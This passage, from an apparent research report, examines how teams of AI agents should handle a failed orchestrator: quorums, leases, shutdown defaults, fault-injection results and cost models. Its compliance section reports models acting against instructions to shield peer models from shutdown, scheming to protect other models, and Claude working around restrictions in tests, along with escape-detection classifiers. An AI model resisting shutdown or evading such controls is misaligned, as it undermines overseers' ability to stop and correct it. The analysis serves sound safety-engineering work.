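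That explanation fits questions about law less well. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that telling each copy of a model to reason in a different way did not work as a remedy on competition mathematics.

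Designers should count causes of failure as well as members. Long before language models, Malkhi and Reiter observed that servers running identical software may fail together, and their method lets a designer list which members could fail together. Five subagents running on the same model would be listed as one group, and no quorum can protect a team whose members could all be wrong at once.

### When only one agent knows the decisive fact

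The subagents in the migration have at least seen different things during the night, so they may share fewer errors than copies that read the same text. But this helps only if they tell each other what they saw and act on it. Anthropic tested this with a hidden-profile task, an experiment that psychologists have long used with people.

Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but additional facts, each known to only one agent, showed that the other option was better. In 400 runs per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups running on Mythos 5, but only 17–36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

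Tossing a coin would have picked the better option half the time. Tied votes, which don't produce a majority, may explain some of the shortfall, but the low scores suggest that discussion often failed to bring out the decisive facts or give them enough weight. Anthropic found that every model understood in the abstract that "consensus is not necessarily evidence", but the models tended not to act on this unless prompted.

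In the migration, all five subagents might know that the website tests passed, while only C knows that 300 copied accounts don't match the originals. A four-to-one vote for the switch would then be a mistake. It would be safer for each subagent to first list what it alone has seen, and for one decision-maker to receive the complete list. An objection backed by evidence should stop the switch until someone has checked it, whatever the vote count.

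### Agreement that changes from round to round

An agent may change its answer after reading another agent's reasoning, whereas a server in Raft can't take back its vote. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* gives an example in which three agents answer a maths problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange their reasoning, the answers become 13, 17 and 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have accepted 17, which was wrong.

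Aegean, a system built in December 2025, uses two thresholds to avoid this. At least α agents must give the same answer, and that answer must keep its support for β rounds in a row. A leader collects the answers and sends them to everyone for the next round. If the leader crashes, the others elect a new one, which asks a quorum for the latest set of answers and continues from there. Aegean can handle agents that crash or stall, but not agents that lie.

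With three models and α set to 2, requiring a second round of agreement raised accuracy on school mathematics from 85% to about 98%. A third or fourth round brought no further gain. Requiring more agents to agree didn't help on olympiad problems, where five models were right about 43% of the time whether three, four or all five had to agree. Unanimity also took 26% longer than a majority.

Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times as fast as a system that waited for every agent in every round, and its accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower. It saved so much time because the slowest model in a round took 11 to 64 times as long as the fastest. On one set of problems, the slowest took an average of 371 seconds and the fastest took 6.

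Aegean's guarantee that answers never get worse depends on the strong assumption that an agent shown several answers will produce one at least as good as the best of them. In the paper's test, a small Llama model improved from 3% to 54% on competition problems after seeing the work of DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 70% on its own. The small model must therefore have rejected or spoiled some correct answers. The hidden-profile results are another reason for doubt, since a wrong consensus that nobody questions can easily last two rounds.

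### Choosing an answer without a leader

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (July 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a leaderless system designed to work even if some agents lie. Worker agents answer a question independently. Evaluator agents then score every answer on five criteria, including logical consistency and agreement with known facts. For each answer, the system computes the geometric median of the scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A few extreme scores barely move this point. In one example, a malicious evaluator gave a malicious worker's answer 100 points and every other answer zero, but the malicious answer still finished last with 28.5.

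The system kept choosing an honest worker's answer when up to six of 14 evaluators were malicious, but failed when seven of 15 were. It can tolerate more than a third of evaluators being malicious because it assumes signed messages and a known limit on delays. Decisions took about 221 seconds regardless of how many evaluators were malicious, because the system never had to replace a leader.

On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs chose 71 correct answers, compared with 64 for a system that accepts a leader's answer once it gets two thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needs only a majority. These comparisons are weak because the researchers did not run the other systems' votes. They assumed that the leader's answer would be mediocre, with just enough support to pass. The malicious answers were also easy to spot, since they contained advertisements and altered numbers.

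A method like this could help the five subagents choose the best of several recovery plans. It would not protect them from a flaw that most of the evaluators share, because the median would reflect it. In the same example, the evaluators gave one wrong answer 83 points and one correct answer 56.

### Which decisions should go to a vote?

Choosing a leader is the decision best suited to a quorum. Several candidates may be equally good, so having only one winner matters more than which candidate wins. Errors shared by the voters do little harm here, and three votes out of five are enough if small programs cast them. A higher quorum makes sense only if someone could tamper with one of those programs.

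Votes on whether the orchestrator has failed are only as reliable as the observations behind them. If all five subagents reach the orchestrator through the same network link and that link breaks, their five reports of silence amount to one observation. The company should run the programs that listen for heartbeats on different machines with separate connections, so that agreement among a majority of them is informative. The majority doesn't have to be right every time, because leases and fencing limit the damage if the team replaces an orchestrator that was only slow.

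An irreversible act needs more than a quorum of subagents. Li and Hai show that the best threshold rises as wrong approvals become more harmful. In their tests, choosing the threshold based on the harm from each kind of error and how often the models erred together reduced losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. This helps with a panel of different models, but in the earlier example, five copies of the same model would approve about 5% of bad switches at any threshold.

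An outside check can reduce this much further. If a person independently catches nine out of ten bad switches, the 5.1% falls to about 0.5%. A program that compares the number of accounts and their balances in the two databases could do similarly well on the errors it can detect, and it would be available at 2:20 a.m. The person has to look at the evidence, because approving the switch just because five agents recommend it adds no independent check.

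Even a correct vote would not replace the principal's approval of the final switch.

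## When should the whole system stop instead of choosing a new leader?

A team should stop when it can quickly reach a safe state, one in which the system will do no further harm if left alone, and when waiting for help would do less damage than a botched succession. In the database migration, the team can pause copying accounts at almost any point and continue later under a standby. It can't safely pause the final switch to the new system, so it shouldn't start that step without an orchestrator.

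### From a pause to a full halt

Under a shutdown default, the system stops unless an authorised party tells it to continue. The strictest version cuts off every agent immediately. A milder one lets each agent finish its current step, save its work and wait for a person.

Engineers have long made this choice for servers. ClusterLabs' *Cluster-Wide Configuration*, part of the manual for the cluster manager Pacemaker, lists the settings that control what a group of servers does when it loses its quorum. Four of them have rough equivalents for a team of agents.

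| Setting | What the servers do | Equivalent for the five subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Carry on as before | All five continue and accept new work from whoever offers it |
| Freeze | Keep running their own services but don't take over those of servers they can't reach | Each finishes its own assignment and takes over nobody else's |
| Stop | Stop all their services | All five stop working but stay available for questions |
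| Fence | Force each other to shut down or restart | The company ends all five programs |

When a group of servers loses its quorum, Pacemaker's default is "stop". That is less drastic for servers than for subagents, because the group may be a minority, and the majority elsewhere can take over its services. If the five subagents stop, no other agents are left to do the work.

Even among servers, "stop" isn't always best. A support article by the Linux company SUSE recommends "freeze" for groups of three or more servers that share a certain kind of file system, probably because the servers must coordinate to close it cleanly and can no longer do so. A team of agents could have the same problem if it needed the orchestrator's approval to stop.

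### Stopping agents that don't cooperate

Leases can limit the subagents as well as the orchestrator. Suppose A's and B's database passwords work for five minutes at a time, and the lease service renews them only while an orchestrator holds a valid lease. If A's password was last renewed at 2:20:10 a.m., just before the orchestrator froze, it expires at 2:25:10. From then on the database refuses A's changes, whether A has agreed to stop, misunderstood the situation or decided to continue.

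The database has to check the password's expiry on every command. Many databases check a password only when a program connects, so an agent with an open connection could keep writing for hours after the password expires. A must also not be able to extend the password's expiry or create a new account.

A standby that needs an idle database before it starts has to wait until the last of these passwords has expired. Pacemaker also relies on waiting when it uses watchdogs, which are timers that restart a machine unless its software keeps resetting them. The other servers wait a set time before they assume that a lost machine has stopped, and ClusterLabs warns that this wait must be longer than the watchdog's timeout.

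### Removing the prize

Shutting down by default also reduces what a subagent could gain by taking over. The ministers in the earlier example were tempted to strike because they valued ruling the country so much. If the company suspends the orchestrator's role as soon as its holder fails, a subagent that declares itself leader gets no passwords and can't direct any work that changes data, so even a small penalty outweighs the gain. The other subagents also don't have to guess whom to follow, because there is no leader. Few kingdoms could have left the throne empty like this, since somebody had to command the army.

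But a subagent with a deadline may still push for the work to continue, and the struggle then shifts from leadership to the power to restart the system. That power should therefore lie outside the team.

### Where the migration can stop

At 2:20 a.m., A is in the middle of a batch. If A marks accounts as moved before it copies them, a halt could leave some accounts marked but missing from the new system. It is safer to copy the batch, have C compare the copy with the originals, and only then mark the batch as moved. If the team halts before the last step, the next orchestrator sees an unmarked batch and safely copies it again over the first attempt.

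Batches should also be short. A can usually finish a two-minute batch before its password expires, but a 20-minute batch would almost always be cut off partway. If B locks a table during repairs and then stops, the lock could block customers' orders all night, so it should expire along with B's password.

While the team is stopped, customers keep placing orders in the live database, so the copies in the new system fall out of date. This is harmless as long as everyone treats the live database as the only valid one and it logs changes for the team to apply later.

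The final switch is different because the team can't safely stop partway through. If half of the website's servers already send orders to the new database when the team stops, each database will contain orders that the other lacks, and the mismatch grows with every sale. The system is safe again only once the switch is completed or reversed. Before the switch starts, the company should therefore give a simple program a tested list of steps for reversing the switch and a password that stays valid long enough to carry them out.

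### What a checkpoint can't restore

A checkpoint is a saved state from which work can continue. It has to cover both the agent and the system it works on, because an agent whose memory stops at 2:00 would misjudge what remains to be done on a database from 2:20. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores both together and gives the agent information about its earlier attempts. Rewinding would suit the new database, which no customers use yet, but on the live one it would erase every order placed since the checkpoint.

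Actions in the outside world are harder to reverse. A restarted agent may also repeat them, and an attacker can exploit this. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent pays Bob $500, and a receipt service that Bob controls then crashes the agent with a malformed reply. When the agent restarts, it pays Bob again.

*ACRFence* proposes a log of irreversible effects that the software checks after a restart. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, a system that records a compensating action for each remote change and carries it out if the agent has to go back. A refund could compensate for a payment, for instance. But some actions can't be compensated for, and a refund can fail too. *Always-On Agents* found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it surveyed, and that even fewer could undo outside effects. A company should assume that its agents can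 do neither until it has tested them.

### When stopping is dangerous

An aircraft can't safely stop in flight, so its computers must keep moving its control surfaces until it lands. If they all switched themselves off, the pilots could lose control. Engineers therefore install several computers, compare their outputs and disconnect one that disagrees while the others keep working.

Whether a self-driving car should stop depends on where it is and how many others stop with it. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, China. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that a suspected system failure had triggered safety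 stops. The police reported no injuries, although there were minor collisions. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide, so a badly designed stop can have consequences well beyond the delay.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis were designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived together that replies were delayed and waiting cars added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

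KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled for at least two minutes. Gioino puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000, so the 1,500 may be a count of stops rather than cars. One emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. In March 2026, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. If 1,500 requests arrived together and each took one minute, all 70 operators would need about 21 minutes to answer them. A company with hundreds of agent teams would face a similar queue if one fault stopped them all and each team needed a person to restart it.

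Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Parking leaves a car in a safe state, which simply stopping in a junction does not.

### What does a stop cost?

Suppose that stopping the migration costs $2,000 for checks and a restart, and a conflict between subagents would cost $100,000 in lost and garbled orders. Stopping is then cheaper on average if the chance of a conflict is above 2%, since 2% of $100,000 is $2,000.

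Some alarms will be false because the orchestrator was only slow. A stop still costs $2,000, but the team had no vacancy to fight over. If *r* is the share of alarms that are real and *S* is the cost of a stop, stopping is cheaper when:

*p* > *S* / (*r* × 100,000)

Here *p* is the chance of a conflict after a real failure. The formula assumes that fencing prevents conflicts after a false alarm. If half the alarms are false, the threshold doubles to 4%.

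Waiting for help adds to the cost. If each hour of delay costs $1,500 and nobody responds from 2:20 a.m. until the staff arrive at 7 a.m., the wait of 4 hours and 40 minutes adds $7,000.

| Situation | Cost of a stop | Stopping is cheaper if the chance of conflict is above |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms real, help arrives at once | $2,000 | 2% |
| Half of alarms false, help arrives at once | $2,000 | 4% |
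| All alarms real, help arrives at 7 a.m. | $9,000 | 9% |
| Half of alarms false, help arrives at 7 a.m. | $9,000 | 18% |

An on-call engineer who responded within 20 minutes would reduce the cost of a stop from $9,000 to $2,500. If the team stopped on one night in ten, having that engineer on call would be worth up to $650 a night.

The answer also depends on how well the company has prepared a successor. Suppose the chance of a conflict after a real failure is 10% if the subagents have to improvise, but 1% with a standby, fencing and limited permissions. Improvising would cost $10,000 on average, so the team would do better to stop until morning. With those preparations, switching to the standby would cost $1,000 on average, less than any of the stops in the table.

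The chance of a conflict is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A team would need to crash its orchestrator about 150 times in a test system, without a single conflict, to be 95% confident that the chance is below 2%. A team that hasn't run such tests has little basis for assuming that it is on the safe side of the threshold.

### Attackers and impatient operators

If the system shuts down by default, anyone who can cut off the orchestrator or the lease service for a few minutes can stop the migration, and could do so every night. Running several copies of the lease service makes this harder. Succession has a similar weakness, since an attacker who can crash one orchestrator may be able to crash its replacement. If the system stops in a safe state, the attacker gains only a delay, which would cost $9,000 in the illustration, compared with $100,000 for a conflict. Bob's second payment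 is an exception because the attacker profits from the restart, so a second unexplained halt should lead to an investigation before anyone restarts the team again.

Operators may also switch the rule off if it halts their work too often. SUSE told customers with groups of two servers to set an older version of its software to "ignore". A majority of two is two, so under "stop" the loss of either server would have halted the other, leaving no backup. For a later version, SUSE told them to keep "stop", presumably because the software had a better way to handle pairs.

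Such operators may be acting reasonably. If nine out of ten alarms are false, even a $2,000 stop is worthwhile only when a real failure has more than a 20% chance of causing a conflict. The remedy is to make the alarm more accurate or the stop cheaper. Waymo chose to give its cars more information about power cuts so they need to ask for confirmation less often.

### Will the agents comply?

Some agents may resist a stop. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports that all eight models evaluated sometimes acted against users' instructions to protect another model from shutdown. According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), some critics suspect that the experiment's design explains much of the result and that the models may have recognised a simulation. Others object that the study treats software as if it were human. The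 researchers replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive.

A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, supports the existence of the effect but not its exact size. For one of the five models, the size differed from the original result by more than 20 percentage points. The effect was also about as strong when the "peer" was a human employee who might lose their job. This is evidence against AI systems having a special loyalty to each other, but it doesn't make a stop any easier to enforce.

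The wording of instructions may matter. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes Google DeepMind research in which models almost never schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. The company should therefore avoid telling A to finish by 6 a.m. whatever happens. This may not be enough, since the peer-preservation prompts reportedly contained no such emphasis.

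Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Neither measure depends on the model agreeing to stop, although the classifier can miss attempts. Expiring passwords don't depend on the model's agreement either, and they don't require detecting an attempt.

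### A graded rule for 2:20 a.m.

The company could combine a short stop with a succession plan made in advance. Permissions for actions that could cause lasting harm would lapse first, and harmless work would continue.

| Permission | When the orchestrator's lease expires | When the subagents' passwords expire | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the final switch or delete data | Lapses | Stays lapsed | The principal |
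| Begin a new batch or lock another table | Lapses | Stays lapsed | The standby, once the lease service has appointed it |
| Finish the current batch or repair | Continues | Lapses | The standby, after checking the unfinished work |
| Compare records, run tests that change nothing, draft instructions | Continues | Continues | No restart needed |
| Send a report to a person | Continues | Continues | No restart needed |

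The table assumes that the switch hasn't begun. If it has, the program that has the rollback steps should reverse it before the team stops.

The lease service could end the stop and appoint the standby by itself if every batch is either complete or unmarked, no action outside the team has an unknown result, and this is the first stop of the night. Otherwise a person has to decide. A false alarm would then usually delay the work by a few minutes, and the engineer on call would be woken only for the difficult cases.

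The subagents shouldn't be able to end the stop, even if all five agree, because copies of one model may share the same mistake. The old orchestrator shouldn't restart itself either. By default, a Pacemaker server similarly stops and stays stopped when it is notified that the others have fenced it.

The person who decides must be reachable and needs a short account of which batches are complete, which actions are uncertain and the consequences of waiting another hour. KQED reports that a California law requires robotaxi companies, from July 2026, to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds. A database team could accept a slower response, but it should set a limit and test it at night. If nobody answers, the migration stays half finished until 7 a.m., and the staff start the day on the old system.

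## Which rules have held up when agent teams were made to fail?

Rules that software enforces have held up best. When researchers deliberately broke parts of a system, locks and version checks kept agents from overwriting each other's work, while agents that could only message each other kept making conflicting changes. There is much less evidence on succession. No published experiment seems to have removed an orchestrator from a working team and recorded whether the subagents competed for its role.

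### How to break a team on purpose

Many faults are rare or depend on exact timing, so engineers can't learn much by waiting for them. With fault injection, they cause a chosen fault at a chosen moment and compare the result with an otherwise identical run without it. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down servers at random. *MA-Mesh* (2026) describes a similar test that kills selected agents in an AI team mid-task.

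Different faults test different rules. Killing the orchestrator of the database migration at 2:20 a.m. would test the succession plan, while freezing it for 45 seconds and letting it resume would test the fencing. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can delay a model's response or a message between two agents. The tool marks the delay in the run's record so researchers can trace its effects.

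### Conversation, instructions and enforcement

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of coordinating teams of three to seven agents. They wrote 48 tasks in which the agents had to share resources, such as a code library that only one agent may use at a time.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a protocol stating which locks each agent may take and which messages it may send. A model checker, a program that tries every possible order of the agents' steps within set limits, then searched the protocol for failures. In one protocol, a developer agent could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and a testing agent could hold the build server while waiting for the repository. If both happened at once, the agents would wait forever, which is called a deadlock. Most runs would avoid this because one agent would usually finish first. The checker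 found the order of steps that causes the deadlock, and Claude used it to repair the protocol.

Other faults were harder to see. In a team writing a survey paper, a data analyst stopped working after answering each researcher's first request. When the reviewer sent one researcher back to revise a section, the researcher asked for new figures and never got them. The reviewer then waited for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. The checker needed 97 steps to reach this deadlock. After two repairs, it went through 7.7 million states without finding another problem. Of the 48 protocols, 30 passed at the first attempt and the rest after at most four repairs.

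Xia and colleagues then had agents carry out the tasks, using two small OpenAI models well behind current ones. The table gives totals for 432 runs per arrangement and model. In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress.

| Arrangement | Lock violations, GPT-5-mini | Lock violations, GPT-5-nano | Deadlock or livelock, GPT-5-mini | Runs that met every objective, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
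| Chat room only | 879 | 1,540 | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Checked protocol as instructions, with tools for locks and messages | 8 | 42 | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| The same, plus a monitor that rejects locks and messages outside the protocol | 0 | 0 | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| A program that handles all locks and messages for the agents | 0 | 0 | 4.5% | 44.7% |

The zeros are expected, because a lock that admits only one agent makes a violation impossible. The agents still tried to break the protocol, and the monitor rejected 1,354 attempts by GPT-5-mini and 2,350 by GPT-5-nano.

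Most of the improvement came before enforcement. Violations fell from 879 in the chat room, where agents had no locks, to 8 once agents had locks and good instructions. The experiment therefore partly compares having locks with not having them. The violations were collisions over a resource, and Xia and colleagues did not record whether any agent claimed authority over another.

Instructions alone were less reliable with the weaker model. When GPT-5-nano replaced GPT-5-mini, the share of objectives that teams met fell by about 15 percentage points under the two enforced arrangements and by 30 to 36 points under the other two.

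Performance also fell as the researchers added faults. With the monitor and GPT-5-mini, teams met 94.8% of their objectives without faults and 84.5% with two faults per run. In a separate comparison on 15 tasks, Xia and colleagues kept the monitor and varied only whether the protocol had passed the checker. Deadlocks and livelocks occurred in 31.1% of runs with unchecked protocols and 14.1% with checked ones. On one software task, both versions met every objective without faults, but with two faults the unchecked version met 70.8% while the checked one still met them all. That task had only three runs per condition, but it illustrates why a company shouldn't judge a recovery plan by how it performs when nothing goes wrong.

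The strictest arrangement had the fewest deadlocks but fully completed fewer than half of its runs, because agents could not work around a tool that failed unexpectedly. Shaikh and colleagues found the same problem in production, where the platform's own controls blocked correct work in 12 of their 147 incidents. One check rejected a standard programming pattern 16 times across four services. In the migration, it would be safer to restrict which changes A can make to the live database than to dictate every step of a batch.

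Checked protocols may also help when an orchestrator fails. Claude finished writing the protocol before the run began, so each agent already had its part of the plan. Xia and colleagues did not remove a leader to test this.

### Why a spare route saved the flat teams

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 29,000 runs. Under message faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks and hierarchical teams 3.2%. Because of how the researchers built the teams, these results support a narrower conclusion than that flat teams are far more robust than hierarchical ones.

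The researchers used 100 tasks, including online shopping, office work and software repair, and ran the agents on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. They withheld messages between agents, delayed them past a deadline, replaced them with old ones, or altered their content.

In the "sequential" team, a planner gives work to a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision. In the "hierarchical" team, a supervisor gives the worker its task and checks the evidence itself. The "flat" team is the same as the sequential one except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent, and its members are no more equal than those in the sequential team.

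The hierarchical and sequential teams both lacked a second route for the evidence. Hierarchy does not explain their failures, since the sequential team completed only 3.3%, not much better than the hierarchical one. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the message carrying the worker's evidence, the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others'. When they withheld an earlier message, before the worker had produced the evidence, the difference was less than one point. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment affected the evidence message, for which the flat team had a second route, so the 53% depends heavily on that choice of faults.

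The researchers also left out faults in the controller's first message, because losing it could prevent the team from starting. So the study doesn't show how a team copes when its orchestrator never gives it any work.

It also doesn't show that flat teams are safer from conflict, because every agent had a fixed role and the researchers measured completed tasks, not rival claims to lead. In the migration, C could send its comparisons to both the orchestrator and a log that the standby reads. This does little harm because both copies should agree. But the database should still accept orders from only the orchestrator or the standby, not both, because a second source of orders can produce a split brain.

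An older study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), ranked the structures in the opposite order. It inserted mistakes into agents' responses and found that hierarchical teams lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. Its hierarchical team had one agent above two others that could also talk to each other, so the agents had more chances to notice a mistake. The two studies tested different faults on differently built hierarchies, so neither ranking applies to teams in general.

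### What a retry can't repair

A standby that takes over can fix some faults, but not all, by repeating whatever failed. Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection on 106 failures caused by message faults. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates repaired 67.9% of them. Checking the evidence, and fetching it again if something was wrong, repaired the other 32.1% and none of the first group.

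The second kind of failure is easy to miss. When a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign. Fetching the evidence again helped only if the new copy came by a route the fault did not affect. In one test, the protected sequential team recovered in all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, and in none when it also affected the replacement.

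*OrchestraBench* supports the same conclusion. In its main recovery test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a chain of calculations while the researchers introduced five kinds of fault, with 30 runs for each. The model recovered every time a tool failed, by doing the calculation itself, and 30% of the time when an assignment was ambiguous. It never recovered from corrupted context, conflicting results or a step taken too early, and retrying only reproduced the error.

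In a further test, a model instructed to look for errors and correct them had a 67% recovery rate from such hidden faults when it was given a trusted copy of the earlier result, but only 8% without it. One model played every role, so this is evidence about how a model handles bad information, not about how a team behaves. Still, a standby that inherits only the orchestrator's notes would have no trusted copy, so it should check those notes against the databases.

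Retrying an interrupted action also risks doing it twice. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted agents' actions at different moments, such as after a support ticket had changed but before the agent received confirmation. Across 200 cases, three simple systems each repeated the action 117 times. A system that gave every action a fixed identifier, kept a log and checked the result never repeated one.

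When Xu switched off the step that checks the ticket system after a crash, the identifier still prevented duplicates, but the agent could not tell what had happened in any of the 100 relevant cases. With full protection, the system handled about one seventh as many actions as an unprotected one. That slowdown would be a serious drawback for a busy website, but it is probably acceptable for the final switch.

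### The nearest tests of a lost leader

Some experiments remove a leader, but that leader is ordinary software, not an AI agent. *S-Bus* made the lead server fail in 30 trials, and the rules protecting shared data held in all of them. A separate test made 9,304 attempts to save changes based on outdated information. None corrupted the data, whereas 56–62% did with the check for outdated information switched off. *S-Bus* also identifies a gap of about five milliseconds during a change of leader in which an unchecked change could get through.

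*HearthNet* (2026) applies similar rules to AI agents that run a smart home. A root agent marks another agent as unresponsive after two missed heartbeats. If a crashed agent returns with an expired lease or an outdated record of the home, the root agent rejects its command. The paper demonstrates this with a returning agent, and the root agent stays in charge throughout the demonstration.

Robot teams come closer to a line of succession. In *MATE-BT* (2026), the next robot on a ranked list takes over when the leader stops responding. Robots that agree on who is still present choose the same leader, but those separated by a broken connection may follow different leaders until the connection returns. These robots follow a fixed program, so they don't contest the result. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), robots that run on language models elect a leader only once, at the start. The paper tests what happens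 when half of the votes are random, but not what happens when the leader disappears.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found orchestrators that had been stopped by accident in a public collection of failed runs. In 26 of the 58 runs from Magentic-One (45%), the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The runs ended there, so the subagents had no opportunity to compete. But the software had in effect taken over the orchestrator's last task, when it should have reported a failure. The people who labelled the collection had mostly blamed other agents, so ordinary failure counts can hide an orchestrator's crash.

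These tests don't show whether subagents would compete to replace a failed orchestrator. The agents in Anthropic's backend experiment never had an orchestrator, and Anthropic's game-building teams never lost their chief executive, whose title had made little difference. In the MPAC test, researchers crashed an ordinary agent, not the coordinator. Aegean can replace a crashed leader, but that leader only collects answers.

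### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test could use a copy of the migration in which nothing real is at stake. It would switch three rules on or off in different combinations: a named standby, a quorum of three out of five, and a shutdown default. The on and off settings of the first two rules give four ways to fill the vacancy.

| Named standby | Quorum | When the orchestrator's lease expires |
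|---|---|---|
| No | No | The subagents have no instructions about who leads. |
| No | Yes | Any subagent may lead once three of the five agree. |
| Yes | No | The standby takes over at once. |
| Yes | Yes | The standby takes over once three of the five confirm the silence. |

The subagents would cast the votes themselves because the test is meant to observe them, though a company should leave voting to small programs. With the shutdown default, passwords that allow changes would expire with the lease and work again only once the rule had produced a leader. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an orchestrator tell its subagents to stop when it shuts down, and that agents left without an orchestrator stop after a time limit. A crashed orchestrator can't send that message, so the test should rely on the time limit.

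Half of the teams would run on a single model and half on a mixture of models, which makes 16 combinations. Each combination would get 20 runs in which the orchestrator crashes, 20 in which it freezes and returns, and 20 with no fault, for 960 runs in all. The runs with no fault are essential because A and B might conflict over a locked table even when the orchestrator is working. In every combination, half of the runs would give A and B instructions that are hard to reconcile.

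This design uses the runs efficiently because researchers would measure the effect of a standby by comparing all 160 crashes with one to all 160 without. If standbys reduced power struggles from 10% of crashes to 2%, the comparison would detect the difference about 85% of the time. The design would be much weaker at showing whether a standby is safe only when combined with a quorum, which would need more runs. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) made similar comparisons across 480 simulations of groups with no leader, a fixed leader or an elected one.

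The agents would need to be able to fight for control, or a peaceful result might only show that their permissions were tight. The researchers could leave the orchestrator's password where every subagent can read it and record who uses it. If a team mixes different models, they should not tell it which model each agent runs on, because labels alone can create factions. In one election that Del Giudice and colleagues recorded, an agent promoting "a unified GPT front" told a rival candidate to stop "splintering the vote".

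Testing beforehand whether the models can choose a leader would also help. On the leader-election task in *AgentsNet*, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.19 out of 1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.00. A team using Claude 3.5 Haiku might end up with several leaders by mistake.

The main outcome would be the share of runs with a power struggle. People who don't know which rules applied should judge this from the records. The other measures would be:

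- takeovers that no other agent opposed but no rule allowed
- attempts to use the orchestrator's password, including failed ones
- minutes with no leader, and minutes with two
- orders lost, garbled or duplicated in the live database
- final switches made without the principal's approval
- the share of accounts moved correctly by 7 a.m.

Damage figures should come from the database's own log, since agents may not know what their actions did. Xu similarly kept a record of effects separate from the tested system's log.

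The runs without a fault would also test for the crown-prince problem, the dilemma that kept Elizabeth I from naming an heir. The problem would be present if a named standby reduced conflict after a crash but interfered more often with a working orchestrator. If power struggles were just as common without a crash, the agents' instructions would be a more likely cause than the vacancy.
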